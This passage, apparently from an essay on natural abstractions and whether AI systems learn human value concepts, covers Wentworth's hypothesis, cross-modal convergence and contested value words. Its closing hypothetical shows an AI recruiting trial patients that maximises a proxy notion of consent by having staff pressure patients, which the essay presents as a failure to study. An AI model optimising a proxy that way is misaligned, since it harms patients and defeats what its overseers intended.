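These concepts also help to predict what people do. If one character in a novel betrays another, later chapters may contain anger, an apology or revenge, and a reader could infer the betrayal from any of several passages. Information about the betrayal is then redundant across parts of the text, and a model that predicts the later parts well from the earlier ones has to encode it.

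If people's values are about latents, as Wentworth argues, an engineer could use an AI system's concepts even if the system did not share people's preferences. The system would only need to have the variable "betrayal", for example, and people could decide separately how much betrayal matters.

One early objection to Wentworth's hypothesis was that ideas such as justice are products of accidental history. This is less of a problem than it seems for systems that learn from human text, because human instincts, whatever their origin, leave traces throughout what people write, and the theorem requires only that these traces be redundant. Another early objection, that cultures form different abstractions, is stronger. The results for "frustration" suggest that a model can learn a different concept for each language, and an engineer couldn't use the theorem to decide which one to use.

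### Why it might not

Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". If no image can, we can't compare text models with image models on this concept, and that comparison gives the best evidence for other concepts. Some value-relevant concepts are at least partly visible. A photograph may clearly show suffering, for example, though it will seldom show whether a contract was fair. According to Lauer's *MoralNet* (2025), Kragel and colleagues showed in 2019 that image features alone can predict people's ratings of emotion. Lauer set out to test whether image features can also predict people's moral intuitions.

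A language model can encode a concept that isn't visible, but for such concepts we lose a way to rule out shared text as the cause of agreement. This loss matters more for values than for visible concepts like dogs, because text describes moral situations in human terms, and a model can predict that text by tracking what people would call unfair. What people would call unfair differs from what is actually unfair when the people involved are deceived. For example, if an employer cheats the staff and nobody ever finds out, the text won't describe it as unfair.

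People also disagree about what value words mean. Someone who writes that a tax is unfair may mean that it takes more from the poor, or that it takes more from people who work harder. To predict what both kinds of writer will say, a model has to encode both meanings and some information about who is writing. Two such models could converge completely and each still contain several concepts of fairness, so people would have to choose among them on grounds other than convergence.

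### Consent as an example

Suppose a hospital asks patients to join a drug trial, and 1,000 of them sign the form. Of these, 900 understood the trial and signed freely. Another 80 had received false information, and the remaining 20 understood the trial but signed under pressure from a doctor.

An ethicist counts a signature as consent only if the patient was both informed and free from pressure. An AI system's simpler concept requires only that the patient was informed. The two agree on 980 of the 1,000 patients, or 98%, so a researcher who compared them on a random sample could easily conclude that the system had the human concept. Uncertainty about the ethicist's verdict is 0.47 bits, and knowing the system's verdict reduces it to 0.14 bits.

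Now the hospital tells the system to recruit as many consenting patients as it can from the next group. If staff explain the trial and leave patients to decide, 60 in 100 sign. If staff explain the trial and then hint that refusing could delay other treatment, 95 sign. The system counts all 95 as consenting, so it uses the second method on everyone. None of them has consented by the ethicist's concept. Agreement has fallen from 98% to zero, although neither concept has changed.

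The system searched for the method with the highest score, which lay in the small region where the two concepts differ. This required no intent to deceive. Russo and colleagues found that models match people best where people agree with one another, but optimisation may lead a system away from those cases.

The theorem doesn't rule this out. Suppose X1 is a transcript of the explanation, X2 is an interview with the patient a week later, and any pressure took place after the transcript ended. The interview shows whether the patient consented in the ethicist's sense, but the transcript shows only whether the patient was informed, which leaves a redundancy error of 0.14 bits. A model that predicts the interview from the transcript as well as possible can therefore lack the ethicist's concept. The error looks small because pressure was rare when the hospital collected the data.

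More varied data would help. If the hospital also recorded what happened after the explanation, a model that predicted the interviews well would have to distinguish patients who signed freely from those who signed under pressure. The hospital could also restrict the system to methods it had used with the 900 clear cases, and accept that fewer patients would sign.
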